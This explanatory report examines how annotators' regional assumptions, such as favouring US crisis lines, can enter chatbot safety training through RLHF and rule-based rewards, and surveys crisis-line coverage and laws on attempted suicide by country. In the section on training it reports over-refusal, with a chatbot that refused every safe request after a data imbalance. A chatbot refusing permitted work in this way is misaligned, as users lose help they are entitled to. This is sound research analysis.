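# Regional Bias in Human Preference Data for AI Safety

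## How human rankings become a chatbot's safety behaviour

Regional bias in human preference data is the tendency of people who rate chatbot replies to favour those that suit users in some countries better than users in others. It matters because developers train chatbots partly on these ratings. The standard example concerns crisis lines, which are phone, text and chat services for people in acute distress. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reported that some people ranking replies for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, favoured those that gave a US crisis line in response to self-harm requests, which does not help users elsewhere.

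A chatbot starts out as a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text. Without further training, it can continue a message about suicide in many ways, some of them harmful. To steer it, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare possible replies, a second model turns their comparisons into scores, and training pushes the chatbot towards replies that score highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the procedure for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. InstructGPT is long obsolete, and developers have since changed the procedure, for instance by using other language models for some of the judging, but the paper is still a useful guide because it describes each step in detail.

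### One message, four replies

Suppose a user writes that they want to end their life and gives no hint of where they live. The developer has the current model generate several replies. Reply A expresses concern and gives the number of a US crisis line. Reply B expresses the same concern and tells the user to contact a crisis line or emergency services in their country. Reply C asks where the user is and whether they are safe now. Reply D apologises in one sentence and ends the conversation.

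An annotator, a person whom the developer pays or recruits to rate model replies, reads all four replies and ranks them following written instructions. Suppose the ranking is A, B, C, D. Ouyang and colleagues showed their annotators between four and nine replies at a time, which gives six pairs for four replies and thirty-six for nine. Each pair becomes one item of preference data, made up of the prompt, the two replies, and which of them the annotator ranked higher. The data doesn't record the reason for the choice. One annotator may prefer A because a specific phone number seems kinder than a general instruction, and another because the number works on her own phone, but both produce identical data. Such unrecorded information is called hidden context.

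The developer then fits a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that an annotator ranks reply A above reply B. r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives the two replies to this prompt, and exp is the exponential function, which raises 2.718… to the power in the brackets. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. As A's score rises further above B's, the probability approaches one. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice.

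The formula can be rearranged to convert a preference rate into a score gap: r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)). If annotators prefer the US number to the general advice in 80% of comparisons, the gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. A rate of 60% gives 0.41 and a rate of 95% gives 2.94. Only the gaps matter, because adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues had a single annotator judge most comparisons, to save money, so a rate like 80% builds up over many similar pairs rather than coming from a vote on one pair.

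In the last step, the chatbot writes new replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. No annotator ranks these replies. A penalty, weighted by β, keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from the model it started as. At the mathematical optimum of this training, the odds of reply A over reply B equal the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β), where r is the reward model's score. With β at 0.02, the value Ouyang and colleagues used, a score gap of 1.39, which corresponds to four in five annotators preferring A, multiplies the odds by roughly 10 to the power of 30. Real training runs stop well short of the optimum, but they can still lead the chatbot to give the majority's preferred reply in nearly every conversation.

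Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compared how annotators, reward models and chatbots weigh conflicting principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Reward models trained on human preferences could closely reproduce the annotators' priorities, but the further step of RLHF did not reliably carry those priorities over into the chatbot. A skew in preference data is therefore a good reason to examine the chatbot, though it does not prove that the chatbot will show the same skew.

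A small amount of data can also change a chatbot's behaviour substantially. In experiments by Mu and colleagues, human safety comparisons made up about 1% of the reward model's data. After the first training run, the chatbot refused every safe request in the evaluation set, an extreme case of over-refusal, which means declining requests it should answer under the developer's own rules. The researchers traced the fault to the annotators' instructions, which asked for varied replies but did not specify how many of the replies to safe requests should be refusals. Only a third of the safe requests came with a refusal that an annotator had marked down, and the reward model ended up scoring refusals almost as highly as helpful answers.

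### What written instructions settle

An annotator can judge a short story by taste, but to judge replies to a message about suicide, they need the developer to decide whether the chatbot should engage, what it must withhold and what tone it should use, because they can't infer those decisions from the prompt. Under the self-harm policy that Mu and colleagues used, the chatbot should apologise with empathy, acknowledge the user's emotional state and refuse to supply methods. For requests that the chatbot should refuse outright, their annotators gave a perfect refusal a 7, a long-winded one a lower score and any reply with forbidden content a 1.

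Changing annotators' instructions can reverse their rankings. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An annotator who followed both sets of instructions could rank the same two replies in opposite orders.

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind measured how much specific rules improve agreement between annotators. While developing a chatbot named Sparrow, they collected 1,078 dialogues in which people tried to provoke a baseline model into breaking a rule. Pairs of annotators independently judged the dialogues against a list of specific rules, such as no threats, and against one general rule not to make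 harmful statements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, annotators reached 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on the general rule. Specific rules therefore increased agreement, though 0.53 still leaves a good deal of disagreement.

No set of instructions covers every case, so annotators have to interpret them. A rule about empathy, for example, settles the tone of a reply but not which country's crisis line it should give. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes every preference judgement as an act of interpretation in which the annotator works out what the user means, applies principles that may be vague or in conflict, decides which one takes priority, and only then picks a reply.

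Some developers have deliberately let annotators use their own judgment. In a passage quoted by Buyl and colleagues, the AI company Anthropic said it largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. For their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to use their "best judgment" and, in borderline cases, to consider which output they would rather receive from an assistant trying to help them. That test encourages annotators to imagine themselves as the user, but with their own phone, hospital and police force. But the same instructions also ask them to be "sensitive to internationality", and remind them that football need not be American football and that "the president" need not be the US president. Mu and colleagues write that when instructions are underspecified, annotators may have to rely on "personal biases".

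Buyl and colleagues tested two public safety datasets against 21 principles for chatbots, using the language model GPT-4o to judge which reply each principle favoured. Where none of the principles disagreed about which reply was better, human annotators had still chosen the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. The annotators had not worked from those 21 principles, and some of the mismatches may be GPT-4o's mistakes. Even so, the figures make it hard to treat a recorded preference as the mechanical application of a rule.

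### The assumed user

To judge whether a reply would help, an annotator needs some idea of who will receive it. When the prompt does not say, the annotator imagines a person with a country and circumstances, whom this report calls the assumed user. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty in general terms. Their annotators had not written the prompts, could not see the context in which customers would use the replies, and might misread what a user intended.

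Annotators may imagine a user who lives in a different country from them, so their nationalities do not show whom they had in mind. Most of the InstructGPT annotators were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. An annotator in Manila working through English prompts for an American company might well picture an American user.

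Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested whether evaluators judge chatbot replies differently when given context missing from the query. They took queries that left out something important, such as the user's location, cultural background, expertise, age or budget, and supplied the missing details as short follow-up questions and answers. In one condition, the chatbots answered the bare query and only the evaluators saw the context. With language models as evaluators, the added context raised GPT-4o's share of wins against Gemini 1.5 Flash from 39% to 54%, reversing the ranking. With human evaluators, the share rose only from 40% to 41%. Human evaluators agreed with one another somewhat more in all three pairs of models tested, by 3 to 5 percentage points, but none of those gains was statistically significant. The experiment supports the idea that judgements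 of a reply depend on who the evaluator thinks is asking, though more firmly for language models than for people, and it did not isolate the effect of country.

Chatbots' default replies may fit some users better than others. In a test by Malaviya and colleagues, a language model rated GPT-4o's default replies as better suited to Western cultural contexts than to others. They call this bias "potential" because human ratings agreed only moderately with the model's.

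Research on annotation can also make unstated assumptions about the user. Buyl and colleagues illustrate a case where principles agree with an example in which the reply "911" ranks above "You should call the emergency telephone number". The vaguer reply is safer unless the prompt places the user in a country that uses 911.

### Facts, laws and norms

An annotator who pictures the wrong user can misjudge a local fact, which is something true in only one place. Reply A, for example, gives a US crisis number. If that number does not connect in the user's country, the reply fails when the user needs it, however warm its wording.

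Attempted suicide is a crime in some countries. An annotator who lives where it is legal may reward a reply that tells the user to ring the police, without realising that the call could expose the user to prosecution.

Annotators also have normative differences, meaning they disagree about what is acceptable, offensive or caring. If a reply urges the user to tell their parents tonight, one annotator may see this as the most caring line in the reply and another may see it as an intrusion, even if both understand the user's situation.

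These cases call for different evidence. Anyone can check a crisis line by contacting the service that runs it or testing the number, and the result does not depend on the checker's values. Agreement among annotators adds nothing here, because a thousand people in one country can all prefer a number that is useless in another. Legal claims can also be checked, though this may take a lawyer, and police practice may differ from the statute. For the advice about parents, there may be no official source to consult. A survey could show that most people in a country find the advice caring, but not that this particular user would, or that the majority should prevail over a minority there who would find it frightening. More annotators from more places do help here, because their views are part of what the developer is trying to find out.

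### Bias and rater diversity

Bias here means a systematic gap between the preferences that annotators recorded and the preferences that would serve the people who use the system. Occasional random misclicks are not bias in this sense, because they mostly average out with more data. An assumption that annotators share about the user's country remains however much data the same pool provides. Bias also depends on who uses the system. A preference for a US crisis line is not biased in a service open only to people in the United States, but the same rankings become biased once the developer offers the chatbot worldwide.

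In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), who regard safety as "socially and culturally situated", deliberately speak of rater diversity rather than bias. They argue that calling a difference between annotators a bias suggests that somebody should remove it by default, when developers may need to know about differences within a population to make a system work in the real world. This argument is strong for normative differences, where averaging the annotators into one verdict discards information, but much weaker for factual errors, such as a phone number that does not connect.

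## The case report: US crisis lines in OpenAI's self-harm rankings

The crisis-line example comes from a single sentence in the introduction to the rule-based rewards paper, where Mu and colleagues use it to illustrate how hard it is to convey a safety policy to annotators. They report only that some annotators in one experiment favoured replies with a US number. They add that fixing such problems often means relabelling data or collecting more, which takes time and money. They report no results that follow up on the observation.

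There is little reason to doubt that this happened, since the researchers ran the experiment and were describing a fault in their own data. The example also supported their proposal to replace much of the human safety data with automated checks. However, they described it in only one sentence, so much about it remains unclear.

### What the researchers did not report

"Some annotators" could mean two people or most of the pool. Mu and colleagues do not report how many annotators there were, which countries they lived in, what instructions they had about crisis lines, or how often they preferred the US number. They also do not describe the competing replies, so the preference is hard to interpret. If one reply gave a US number and the other named no service, an annotator in Nairobi might choose the US number because it offered something to act on. Language models write most of the replies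 in this kind of work. If the model tended to produce US numbers, a preference for any phone number would look the same as a preference for American ones. To separate the two preferences, researchers would need to show annotators the same reply with a US number and with another country's number.

The researchers blame underspecified instructions, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

The paper gives more detail about the annotators who produced the safety rankings for its main comparison. They knew OpenAI's policies and had labelled similar prompts for several months. For each prompt, they generated four replies, rated them, and supplied an ideal reply, either by copying an existing one or writing their own. According to the paper, collecting such data well requires weekly audits of a sample of labels to find gaps in the instructions. The paper does not say whether the crisis-line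 rankings came from this group. If they did, the problem occurred despite months of practice and detailed scoring guidelines. If they came from an earlier round with vaguer instructions, one extra line about the user's country might have been enough to prevent it.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the published material. In the checklist attached to the conference version, Mu and colleagues state that the work involved neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects, so they mark the question about including participants' instructions and pay as not applicable. OpenAI's code and data release, *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024), contains a small set of hand-labelled replies and some synthetic examples, but its description lists no annotator rankings.

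### The printed example

Mu and colleagues print one self-harm request, in which a user asks how to end their life, and the replies from three chatbots. The chatbots were the same size but had different safety training.

The baseline chatbot learned only from helpfulness rankings, which included no requests for unsafe content. Its reply expressed sympathy, suggested a mental health professional or a support line in the user's area, and gave the phone number of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, a US service. The researchers labelled this reply "less good" because it contained US-specific resources.

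Another chatbot, also trained on the human safety rankings, replied that it was sorry the user felt this way and told them to talk to someone about what they were experiencing, but gave no phone number. The researchers labelled this reply "less good" too, because it did not encourage the user to seek professional help.

The chatbot trained with rule-based rewards told the user they were not alone, gently suggested that a mental health professional might be able to provide comfort, and declined the request. The researchers labelled its reply "ideal".

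The example gives no evidence that the annotators' preference reached a model. The baseline's reply included the number, but it cannot reflect that preference because the baseline was trained without safety rankings. The chatbot that was trained with them left the number out.

It does not rule that out either. The researchers print one reply per chatbot, and a second try with the same prompt might have produced a number. They may also have corrected the crisis-line rankings before training, or the rankings may belong to a different experiment.

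The example suggests that a chatbot can default to US services without any self-harm rankings. The default may come from pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from a large body of text, or from the example conversations and helpfulness rankings that the baseline learned from afterwards. We can't tell which from one reply. If the default exists before the self-harm rankings are used, removing the annotators' preference for US numbers may not be enough, and annotators may also need to rank replies that default to US services lower.

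The baseline's reply is also less harmful than a US number alone would be, because a user in Dublin would read the advice about a support line in their area before reaching the US number. The example doesn't show whether a person in acute distress would follow that advice or try the number first.

### A small imbalance with a large effect

The same project provides better evidence that a small fault in safety rankings can affect a chatbot's behavior. As the previous section described, the first chatbot that Mu and colleagues trained on safety rankings refused every safe request because of an imbalance in about 1% of the reward model's data.

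The training set contained 2,679 safe requests and 2,679 that called for a firm refusal. If each unsafe request supplied one refusal with a top rating, and a third of the safe requests supplied one with a low rating, the reward model was trained on about 2,679 highly rated refusals and 893 low-rated ones. This matches the reported ratio of three to one.

The researchers discovered the problem only after they had finished training the chatbot, which by then had a "perfect" safety score. To repair the data, they replaced one of the weaker replies to each safe request with a refusal from a hand-compiled list of about 50. They then retrained the reward model and chatbot. The printed example shows this corrected version.

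The self-harm rankings were a much smaller part of the data. Human labelers classified 513 of the 5,871 safety training prompts, about 9%, as self-harm requests that called for a careful, sympathetic refusal. With four replies per prompt, these would have produced at most about 3,100 comparisons. If every prompt produced a similar number of comparisons, the self-harm prompts supplied less than 0.1% of the reward model's data.

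Although these few thousand comparisons were a small share, they may have been nearly all the direct evidence in the reward model's training data about how to answer such requests, because the helpfulness rankings contained none. A consistent preference for US numbers among them could plausibly affect replies on that one subject. The size of the effect can't be judged from the refusal fault, since a model can refuse any request but crisis lines are relevant to only a few.

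A developer would also notice the first fault more easily than the second. The researchers caught that fault because their evaluation counted refusals of safe requests. They report no evaluation that checked which country's crisis line a reply gave, so a chatbot that sent every user to a US number could have passed all their tests.

### How rule-based rewards work

A rule-based reward is computed from written yes-or-no rules that a language model checks. Lilian Weng, a co-author of the paper and then OpenAI's head of safety systems, argued in an interview for VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research* that asking people to pick the safer reply gives them nothing definite to follow. She said that once a developer has made the instructions precise enough for people, it has rules that it could give to a model instead.

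The method starts from a policy that sorts requests by the kind of reply they should get. In a hard refusal, the chatbot apologises briefly and says it cannot help. In a soft refusal, it gives the empathetic reply prescribed for self-harm requests. It answers all other requests in full. Mu and colleagues then build the reward in five steps.

1. **Propositions.** The researchers break the policy down into statements about a reply that are either true or false, such as "contains a short apology" or "provides resources or references". They found that language models judged narrow statements like these more accurately than they rated a reply against the whole policy.

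2. **Rules.** For each kind of request, the researchers specify which propositions should be true and which should be false. The combinations sort replies into five classes, from ideal down to replies that contain disallowed content.

3. **Grading.** A language model called the grader receives the request, the reply, a description of the policy and a few worked examples, and answers yes or no to each proposition. The probability it assigns to "yes" becomes a number between 0 and 1. To tune the grader's instructions, the researchers labelled 518 replies by hand. Against those labels, their largest grader was right 93.6% of the time on average, and their smallest only 43.8%.

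4. **Adding the scores.** The method multiplies each of the grader's numbers by a weight and adds the results to the score from the ordinary reward model:

R_total(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + w₂φ₂(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

Here p is the prompt, c is the chatbot's reply, and R_rm is the reward model's score. Each φ is a feature, which is one of the grader's numbers, and each w is its weight. A positive weight rewards a feature and a negative weight penalises it. The 23 features for self-harm requests are 18 propositions and the probabilities of the five classes.

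5. **Fitting the weights.** The researchers have a language model write four replies of known quality to each prompt. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one reply with the forbidden content. An algorithm then looks for weights that put the replies in the right order, by minimising the average of this penalty, known as a hinge loss, over all pairs:

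max(0, 1 + R_total(p, worse reply) − R_total(p, better reply))

The penalty is zero when the better reply leads by at least one point. If its lead is smaller, or the worse reply is ahead, the penalty is the number of points by which the better reply falls short of a one-point lead.

A made-up case shows how this could override a preference for US numbers. Suppose four in five annotators prefer a reply with a US number to one with general advice, so the reward model scores the reply with the number 1.39 points higher, as calculated in the previous section. Suppose also that the rules rank the general advice higher. Before any weights are set, the penalty for this pair is 1 + 1.39 = 2.39. The grader gives a probability of 0.95 that the reply with the number provides resources and 0.05 that the other one does, a difference of 0.9. If no other feature differs, a weight of about −2.66 (−2.39 /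 0.9) removes the penalty. It takes 2.52 points from the reply with the number and 0.13 from the other, leaving the general advice ahead by one point. In practice, the algorithm fits all the weights together over thousands of pairs, so no single pair determines any of them.

This approach partly addresses the hidden-context problem, because the reason for a score is written down as a proposition that anyone can inspect and dispute. It is also easier to change. If the policy on crisis lines changes, the developer can edit a rule and refit the weights in a couple of minutes on a laptop, although it still has to train the chatbot with the new reward. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company has used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

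The grader can add its own biases, and OpenAI warns that biased models may amplify the problem when they supply the rewards. The effect on crisis lines depends on the wording of the proposition. A grader can check whether a reply contains any resource without information about the user's country, but if it has to check whether the resource is suitable, it might approve a US number for the same reason that the baseline chatbot produced one.

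### What the rules reward in a self-harm reply

For self-harm requests, Mu and colleagues require an empathetic apology, gentle encouragement to seek help and a suggestion of professional help. They treat several other features as desirable, including giving a disclaimer, avoiding urgent language and providing no resources.

The researchers marked down the baseline's reply in the printed example for giving *US-specific* resources, but that last rule covers resources of any kind. A correct British number for a user in Britain would count against a reply as much as an American one. Giving a number doesn't disqualify a reply under these rules, but the chatbot scores higher if it leaves the number out.

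The rules also list asking the user for more information as undesirable. Reply C in the previous section's example would therefore lose points for asking where the user is and whether they are safe, even though knowing the location would let the chatbot choose a crisis line that works there. Reply A would lose points for providing a resource, the US number. Reply B, which tells the user to contact a crisis line or emergency services in their country, comes closest to what the rules reward, as long as the grader does not count the mention of a crisis line as a resource or find the wording too urgent.

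The reply that the researchers labelled ideal is vaguer still. It mentions mental health professionals and people who care, but no crisis line, emergency number or directory of services. This avoids the regional error of giving a user in Kenya an American number, but it also means that a user in the United States does not get one that would have worked. The omission may matter little to someone who already knows whom to call, but anyone else has to look for help at a moment when searching may be difficult.

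Mu and colleagues do not explain why they chose the rule against resources, so it may have nothing to do with the annotators' rankings. They also describe their content policy as a simplified example that does not reflect any real one, so the rules are not evidence of how ChatGPT behaved at the time. OpenAI's more recent descriptions of ChatGPT, by contrast, do include crisis resources. *Helping people when they need it most* names different services for users in the United States, Britain and elsewhere, and *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* promises "localized crisis resources".

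The method does not require the blanket rule. A developer could write a proposition that is true only when a reply gives a crisis line from the wrong country. The grader would then need the user's location and an up-to-date list of services, and the paper's set-up provides neither.

### What the results measure

For their main results, Mu and colleagues had members of the research team judge replies from the three chatbots without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. The judges checked how often the replies were free of disallowed content and how often the chatbots did not refuse safe requests. The F1 score combines the two percentages and falls sharply if either one is low.

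| Training | Free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rankings only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety rankings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The chatbot trained on human safety rankings was the safest by this measure, but it refused about 15% of safe requests even after the researchers had repaired the data. Rule-based rewards reduced that rate to 3%, but just under 3% of the resulting chatbot's replies contained disallowed content. Which chatbot is better depends on how a developer weighs the two kinds of error, and the F1 score gives them equal weight.

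In another test, the researchers added rule-based rewards to the reward model trained on human safety rankings, and over-refusals fell by 16%. This is the paper's closest evidence that written rules can correct a fault that came from human rankings, though the fault was over-refusal rather than a preference for one country's services.

None of these figures measures localisation, which means fitting a reply to the user's country. The human evaluation used 283 requests that the chatbot should answer and 70 that it should firmly refuse, but none of the self-harm requests that call for a soft refusal. The automated evaluation included 185 of those, but it checked for disallowed content, which does not include crisis numbers from the wrong country. It also relied on the same propositions used for training, so it could not reveal problems that those propositions did not cover.

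The researchers looked separately at the style of self-harm replies and found it poor under their default settings. It improved when they added self-harm prompts to the training data, going from about a quarter as many as the safe requests to roughly as many. If they scored style here as they did for hard refusals, by the share of replies that met every condition for "ideal", a chatbot could raise its score by leaving out crisis lines, even ones that work.

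## The documentary record: crisis services and laws by country

An annotator or grader needs to know which crisis services operate in each country to mark down a reply that gives a crisis line from the wrong one, and for some replies they also need to know the law. Official documents and service records hold part of this information. They can show whether a reply would be correct for a user in a given country, but not what annotators prefer or what chatbots write.

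### Coverage of crisis lines

Figures for worldwide coverage come from ThroughLine, a New Zealand company that matches people in distress with nearby services and counts several chatbot developers among its customers. In *From Idea to Impact* (2024), an interview on the website of LifeLine International, an association of crisis lines, ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, said the company listed over 1,300 services in 130 countries and that about 90 countries had no active crisis line. In April 2026, Reuters reported in *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* that the network had 1,600 helplines in 180 countries.

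The 2024 figures add up to about 220 countries, well above the United Nations' 193 member states, so Taylor was probably counting some territories separately. If the total is still 220, about 40 places now have no listed service. Neither source explains the fall from 90. New lines may have opened, existing ones may have joined the network, or the company may have changed what it counts. ThroughLine also directs people to help with domestic violence and eating disorders, so some of the 180 countries may have no line for people who are suicidal, and the number without one could be higher than 40.

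Neither set of figures covers opening hours or languages. A crisis line that closes at six in the evening counts the same as one open 24 hours a day, and a line whose staff speak only the capital's main language counts as serving the whole country.

Published numbers also go out of date. Taylor estimated that 20% to 50% of the data in online lists of the world's helplines is inaccurate. This is a rough figure from a company that sells a checked alternative, and an inaccurate entry may still list a working phone number. Still, it suggests that an annotator who checks a number against the first list they find may well get a wrong answer. ThroughLine contacts each service every six to nine months to confirm its details, and regularly tests phone numbers, text numbers and websites.

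Preference data does not get this kind of upkeep by default. If an annotator prefers a reply because it gives a working number for a crisis service, and the service later closes, the data will still favour that number until somebody removes the comparison.

In the United States, 988 reaches the national crisis line. Capital FM's *Canada suspends plans to expand assisted dying to people with mental illness* gives the same number for Canada's Suicide Crisis Helpline, so a chatbot that gave everyone 988 would look well localised in a test that covered only those two countries.

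### Where attempting suicide is a crime

The World Health Organization reported in a 2023 policy brief that suicide and attempted suicide were illegal in at least 23 countries. Ten are in Africa: Gambia, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda. Eight are in Asia and the Middle East: Bangladesh, Brunei, Jordan, the Maldives, Myanmar, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The others are the Bahamas, Grenada, Saint Lucia, Papua New Guinea and Tonga.

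Other counts differ slightly. LifeLine International (2023) counted 25 countries, home to more than 850 million people, and another 27 where the legal position was unclear. UnitedGMH (2024), a charity that campaigns on mental health, also counted 25, and its *How to Advocate for Suicide Decriminalisation* (2025) counted 24. The 2025 list includes Afghanistan, which the WHO's list does not.

Counts of countries that punish attempted suicide differ partly because some include only written criminal codes, while others also include religious law. The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) cites a 2016 review of criminal codes in 192 countries and states, which found 25 with specific punishments for attempted suicide and 10 more where courts could punish it under Sharia.

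Countries that punish suicide attempts usually set a maximum penalty of one to three years in prison, a fine, or both. The WHO notes that the fine can greatly exceed the monthly minimum wage, and that a criminal record can make it harder to get official documents and find work.

Laws against attempted suicide have changed quickly. IASP's *Policy Position on the Decriminalisation of Attempted Suicide* (2019), which the association updated in 2026, lists six countries that have repealed them since 2020: Singapore, Guyana, Pakistan, Ghana, Malaysia and India. Pakistan has since reversed its repeal. The table gives the most recent changes, drawn from IASP and, for Pakistan and Nigeria, also from news reports.

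| Country | Recent change | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana, Malaysia | Parliament repealed the offence in 2023 | No longer an offence |
| India | A new criminal code dropped the general offence in 2024 | No longer a general offence |
| Jordan | A 2022 amendment created an offence of attempting suicide in public | Up to six months in prison and a fine |
| Kenya | The High Court declared the offence unconstitutional in January 2025 | Still on the statute book until parliament repeals it |
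| Nigeria | The federal cabinet approved repeal in August 2026 | Still an offence while parliament considers the change |
| Pakistan | A religious court struck down the 2022 repeal in May 2026 | Up to one year in prison, a fine, or both, with an appeal pending |

A correct answer about a country's law can quickly become wrong, as happened in Pakistan. Chaudhry (2026) reported in *Federal Shariat Court restores Section 325 criminalising suicide attempt* that on 18 May the court restored the section of the penal code that makes attempting suicide a crime. An annotator who checked the law in April would have found that it was not a crime. By June, that annotator's rankings would have reflected a law that no longer applied.

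A Kenyan court has ruled that criminalising attempted suicide violates the constitution, but the offence remains in the penal code, and the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) warns that police may continue to enforce it. Telling a Kenyan user only that attempted suicide is legal, or only that it is illegal, would therefore be misleading.

Knowing someone's country may not be enough to identify the law that applies to them. Pulse Nigeria's *Attempted suicide is still a crime in Nigeria* (2026) explains that one criminal code applies mainly in the south, while another applies in the north and the capital territory. Both allow up to a year in prison for attempted suicide, but the northern code lets a court impose a fine instead.

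### When calling for help carries a legal risk

A call to the police can expose a user to prosecution in countries where attempted suicide is a crime. IASP reports that fear of arrest also affects whether people call an ambulance, describe an injury honestly to a doctor, or return for further care. People in places including Ghana and Kenya have described having police officers at their hospital bedsides and being detained while still unwell.

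These accounts come from campaigns for repeal. IASP acknowledges that there are few of them, partly because people at risk of prosecution can't speak safely. It also says that many countries with such laws rarely prosecute, and that the effect of unenforced laws needs more research. The records therefore show that the risk exists, but not how likely a given call is to end in an arrest.

But a person who has already hurt themselves may die without an ambulance, and a chatbot that discouraged calling one because of a seldom-used law could do far more harm than one that ignored the law. The balance is different for someone who is thinking about suicide but has not acted, because a relative, a doctor or a crisis line may be able to help without involving the police.

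The countries where police involvement is riskiest may also have the fewest alternatives. In the LifeLine International interview, Taylor said that the legal status of suicide is critical to whether a helpline can operate. Even the general advice in Reply B from the first section is a problem in some places, because no crisis line exists there and calling the emergency services could lead to prosecution.

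Repealing laws against attempted suicide can make the same advice safer. When Malaysia repealed the offence, it also gave crisis intervention officers the power to take people into care rather than custody. Police in Singapore moved from enforcement towards crisis support, according to IASP.

### Duties to report, and the treatment of minors

The law can also affect the person a user confides in. In the Nigerian Tribune's *Tinubu seeks decriminalisation of attempted suicide, proposes support for victims*, Taiwo Obindo, president of the Association of Psychiatrists of Nigeria, argues that the country must repeal its law against attempted suicide before it sets up counselling centres. He says Nigerian law also penalises people who know of someone's plan and do not report it, which puts counsellors at risk. If he is right, a reply that urges a Nigerian user to confide in a friend could get that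 friend into legal trouble.

Norms differ on whether parents should be told when a child threatens self-harm, and California now has a law that covers part of this question. *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes Senate Bill 1119, which requires companion chatbot companies to notify parents in certain cases if their child threatens self-harm. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT.

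The duty falls on the company, so it does not settle what the chatbot should write to the child, but it does change the consequences of the conversation. A promise of complete confidentiality that might be true elsewhere could be false for a teenager in California. Annotators who find notification intrusive may still prefer the reply that makes this promise.

A New York law on chatbots and minors takes effect in January 2027. According to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*, the chatbots it covers may not encourage minors to keep their conversations secret or to avoid seeking help from professionals or appropriate adults. They also may not use information about a minor's mental health that they acquired in an earlier session. This second restriction protects privacy, but it could also stop a chatbot from using what a child had previously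 told it about self-harm.

### What companion-chatbot laws require

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Companion chatbots are AI systems that hold continuing conversations with users, often in a human-like way, though definitions vary by state. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

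California's Senate Bill 243 added section 22602 to the state's Business and Professions Code. The section bars a company from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, "including a suicide hotline or crisis text line" (California Legislature, *CA SB243*). The clause does not require the service to operate where the user is.

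New York's equivalent, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. It lists the 988 line, a crisis text line, "or other appropriate crisis services", and does not mention location either. A lawyer could argue that a service the user can't reach is not "appropriate", but the named example is American, and a company that gave everyone 988 would be following the text closely.

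The omission makes sense in a state law. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* notes that California's law covers companies that make a chatbot available to "a user in the state". Nearly all of those users can call a US number. But a company that uses one protocol worldwide could comply with both California's and New York's laws while sending a user in Kenya to an American service. The laws therefore give developers little reason to check that a crisis line works abroad.

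These laws may still make the problem easier to observe. The California law requires companies to publish details of their protocols, which could reveal whether they choose crisis services by location. Colorado's law will require reports on how often chatbots flag suicidal or self-harming behaviour, according to *Signed! AI Chatbot Protections Bill*, a release from the bill's sponsors on EIN Presswire. A count of flags alone would not show where the chatbot sent each user.

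### Other requests whose answer changes at a border

Suppose a user writes that their father has terminal cancer, wants help to die, and would like to know his options. Medically assisted dying has been legal in Canada since 2016, and section 241.2 of the Criminal Code sets out who is eligible, so a useful reply there would explain how he can ask for an assessment. A reply written for a Canadian family could lead a family in England or Wales to break the law, because section 2 of the Suicide Act 1961 makes it a crime there to encourage or assist a suicide, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Euronews' *UK Parliament votes down assisted dying bill in England and Wales* (2026) reported in September that a bill to allow assisted dying there had failed to become law.

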